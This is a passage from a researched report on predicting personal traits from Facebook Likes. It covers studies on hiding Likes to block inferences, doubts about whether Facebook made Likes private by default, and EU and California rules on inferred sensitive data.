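| Average of 23 traits | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 50.6 |

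Hiding about seven Likes, or 2% to 3% of a user's total, is usually said to be enough to block an inference, but for rare traits that average mostly reflects people whom the model got wrong. Men whom the model labelled gay had to hide 5.7 Likes on average to escape the label. The average was 10.9 for those who were gay and 3.2 for those who were straight, which implies that about 32% of the men labelled gay were gay (0.32 × 10.9 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 5.7). Muslims had to hide 28. High IQ is an exception, as people who had it needed to hide fewer Likes than people wrongly labelled as having it.

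Chen and colleagues also shuffled the Likes at random among users, keeping each page as popular as before. Users then had to hide fewer than four Likes for each trait, and usually fewer than two. Real users have to hide more because their Likes repeat the same information.

A company can make hiding much harder by using a model that counts similar Likes separately. Logistic regression, the 2013 method, spreads the weight across pages that the same people tend to Like. Naive Bayes treats every page as independent evidence, so ten similar Likes count for nearly ten times as much as one, and a user has to hide most of them. Switching to it raised the average number of Likes a user had to hide from seven to 50, and for women to more than 300. Accuracy, measured by AUC, fell by about 5% on average, excluding the gender model. A company could therefore offer a cloaking tool and quietly choose a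 model that makes it nearly useless.

### New Likes undo the protection

Chen and colleagues assumed that the model stayed fixed and looked at users at a single moment. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, tested what happens as people keep Liking things. They removed half of each user's Likes at random, trained models on the rest, hid the Likes needed to bring each targeted user below the cut-off, and then restored the removed Likes in stages, as if the user had just clicked them.

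They illustrate the result with a user they call John, who had 88 Likes. His score for being a Republican was 0.161, above the 0.148 cut-off for the top 5%, so the model labelled him a Republican. Hiding his Likes for "Conservative" and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A lowered his score to 0.140. Once he had 175 Likes, including one for the politician Sarah Palin's page, his score was 0.225 even with the first two still hidden. The cut-off had risen to 0.194 because other users had new Likes too, but his score was above it, and the model labelled him a Republican again.

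For most people, the hidden label came back as they added new Likes. Among users who had hidden the model's label of male, 57.6% still avoided it after gaining 10% more Likes, but only 21.5% did after their Likes had doubled. More than 80% of those who had hidden the Republican label got it back. Starting with a stricter cut-off, so that users hid a few more Likes than necessary, helped only for a while.

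Goethals and colleagues proposed hiding whole topics instead. They used a method similar to singular value decomposition to sort the pages into 50 groups, one clearly about right-wing politics and another about Christianity. When John hid his two pages, the tool also hid every other page in the same groups, including any he Liked later. This lowered his score on 175 Likes to 0.126, well below the cut-off. For the label "male", 86.6% were still protected after their Likes doubled, up from 21.5%. Groups based on Facebook's own page categories worked less well and hid more pages, probably because a category such as "Public Figure" mixes politicians with other public figures.

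Hiding topics removes more Likes than hiding single pages. John kept 173 of his 175 Likes when he hid single pages, but only 149 when he hid topics. To measure the effect on personalisation that a user might want, the researchers predicted the Big Five personality traits from the remaining Likes. Accuracy fell more when people hid topics than when they hid single pages, and it fell most when they were hiding their gender. Most of the losses were fairly small, but the researchers couldn't say how much a small loss would matter to a user who likes relevant recommendations.

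The myPersonality data don't record when people clicked, so John's "future" Likes are a random half of his real ones, and the simulation doesn't account for changes in his tastes. More seriously, the researchers recalculated the cut-off as Likes accumulated, but they don't describe retraining the model on data from people who were hiding Likes. If many Republicans hid "Conservative", a retrained model might give more weight to Chick-fil-A, a possibility neither study tested.

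Both kinds of cloaking also need the company's cooperation, since only the company knows the weights. Some researchers have tried giving people their own estimate of what their data reveal. *Raising Awareness of Conveyed Personality In Social Media Traces* (Xu, Gou and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that estimated a Facebook user's Big Five scores from the words in their posts, showed how much each post contributed and let the user edit, hide or delete it. The 16 people who tried it, all from one technology company, became more aware of what their posts might convey. But they wanted more practical suggestions about what to change, and they weighed the impression they made against a wish to keep a record of their past.

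### Did Facebook hide Likes because of the study?

The best-known response to the 2013 paper is Facebook's reported decision to make Likes private by default within weeks. Kosinski and Wang have described this change, and Morgan reported it in 2018. The earliest of these accounts, Grassegger's from December 2016, adds that Facebook phoned Kosinski on the day of publication to threaten a lawsuit and offer him a job. None of the accounts cites a Facebook announcement, and both journalists had interviewed Kosinski, so the story may come entirely from him. Grassegger also places the change after a summary of findings that includes the comparison with friends and spouses, which was not published until 2015.

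Facebook's posts from the time don't confirm that it changed who could see a user's Likes by default. On 13 March 2013, two days after the paper appeared online, Yao (2013), in *Improvements to Timeline*, announced new profile sections for music, films, television and books but did not mention the default. Two weeks later, Osgood (2013), in *Platform Updates*, told developers that a new games section would follow each person's privacy settings. Facebook (2013) listed two other announcements from around that time, a new look for the news feed and a phone product called Home.

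According to Burnham, in *Facebook Redesigns Timeline...Again*, the redesign let users who added a book or film to their lists choose whom to share it with. A choice of audience isn't the same as a private default, though, and a company can change a default without announcing it.

Later evidence is no clearer on whether Facebook made Likes private by default. By 2018, its help page *What is public information?* did not list Likes among the details that are always public, such as profile pictures and user IDs. This means users could hide their Likes, but it doesn't show that Facebook hid them by default. *“Liking” Facebook Page Categories*, an anonymous, undated guide from Fixwires, states that the default is public, but it is poor evidence. Such a change is plausible but undocumented, and nothing on record shows that the paper caused it.

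X, formerly Twitter, made a similar change in June 2024, when it hid users' likes from everyone except the author of the liked post. In a notice the day before, the company said this was "to better protect your privacy" (Michigan Public, *X now hides your 'likes' from other users*, 2024). *When “Likers” Go Private* (2026) compares engagement with 154,122 posts before and after the change.

Hiding Likes from the public protects people from strangers who might collect them, but not from the platform, which still has a record of every click. It would not have stopped Kogan's app in 2014 either, because the app collected people's Likes through their friends.

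### The removal of advertising categories

Facebook's clearest documented step came in January 2022, when it stopped letting advertisers choose audiences by interests related to health, race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. It removed options such as "Gay Pride", "Islamic Calendar" and "Lung Cancer Awareness". Goethals and colleagues cite an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, which found that "Hispanic Culture" had gone but "Spanish Language" remained. Facebook later removed more options, but Goethals and colleagues doubt that it could ever remove every page from which a sensitive trait could be inferred. They also note that climate campaigners and medical researchers complained that they could no longer reach the people they wanted.

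The removal does not stop advertisers from targeting by personality, since "Stargate" and the other pages behind the 2017 advertisements would not be considered sensitive. Facebook can also still use information that advertisers can't select. According to the small print on Facebook's privacy controls, quoted in *Performing Platform Governance*, opting out of advertisements based on, say, a job title did not stop the company from using the job title to put the person in other categories.

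Outsiders have had trouble checking what remains. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* reports that Facebook threatened legal action in 2020 against New York University researchers who were collecting user-donated data on how political advertisements were targeted, and that it closed their accounts.

### Inferred traits as sensitive data in Europe

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives extra protection to some personal data, including data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may not use such data without a special justification, such as the person's explicit consent. For years it was unclear whether this protection covered traits that a company had inferred from other data.

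In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU Court of Justice ruled that publishing data that can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. Lithuania required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, including a partner's name, and a state ethics commission published such declarations online. Readers can usually deduce from a partner's name whether the couple is of the same sex, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself.

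A partner's name reveals far more about sexual orientation than a Like for Britney Spears, so the ruling left open how strong a clue has to be to be protected. The Court has since interpreted the protection broadly. In a 2023 case about Facebook, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, although the customer might have been buying the medicine for somebody else. A model that labels men as gay from their Likes would very probably fall under the same rule, even when it mislabels straight men.

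Other EU laws build on the same list. Since February 2024, online platforms may not show advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data. Since October 2025, online political advertisers have needed a person's explicit consent to target them with personal data, and may not use sensitive data for profiling at all. These political advertising rules come closest to outlawing what Cambridge Analytica did. Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU the month they took effect.

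In 2025, a leaked draft of the European Commission's plan to simplify its digital laws would have narrowed the definition of sensitive data to information that directly reveals a trait, undoing the 2022 ruling. The Commission left that change out of the proposal it published in November.

Personality and intelligence aren't on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, so a score for neuroticism gets only the protection given to any personal data, unless it amounts to information about someone's mental health. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activity, so it may not apply to a person who privately pastes a neighbour's posts into a chatbot and asks what the neighbour is like.

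### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that European law pays too much attention to the data a company collects and too little to the conclusions it draws. They pointed to a 2014 case in which applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis in their files. The Court of Justice held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not.

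"A Right to Reasonable Inferences", a 2019 paper by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposed a new legal right covering inferences that are invasive or could damage a person's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. People could then challenge the inference.

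An employer that estimated applicants' intelligence from their Likes would struggle to meet these requirements, because it would have to defend treating a Like for curly fries as evidence of intelligence and admit how imprecisely Likes predict any one person's score. The requirements would probably not apply to an advertiser making the same estimate, since choosing who sees an advertisement is rarely an important decision about anyone.

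No legislature has adopted the proposal in full. The Court of Justice moved partly toward it in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a system used their data to reach such a result. This right covers only automated decisions with serious effects, and people still have no general right to reasonable inferences.

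### California

California's privacy law defines personal information more broadly than the GDPR does. Its definition includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends", behaviour, attitudes, intelligence and abilities, which covers most of what the 2013 models predicted. In March 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business made them itself from public information, but that the business need not reveal its algorithm.

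A Californian could therefore ask a company for their extraversion score and have it deleted in some circumstances. But the law mostly helps people who know or suspect that a company has profiled them. State rules that took effect in January 2026 put more of the burden on businesses. Businesses must now assess the risks before using automated systems to infer the intelligence, abilities or predispositions of job applicants, employees or students from systematic observation. They have until the end of 2027 to assess systems already in use.

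### The ban on inferring traits from faces

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice, to infer their race, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a system that estimates social media users' politics from their photos to send them political messages. The ban would also cover using the 2017 face study's method to sort real people by orientation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

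The ban doesn't apply to Likes, purchases or written posts, because they are not biometric data. It also doesn't cover estimates of personality or intelligence, even from a face. A company could avoid the ban by guessing its users' politics from their Likes instead of their photos, although the GDPR's rules on sensitive data would still apply.
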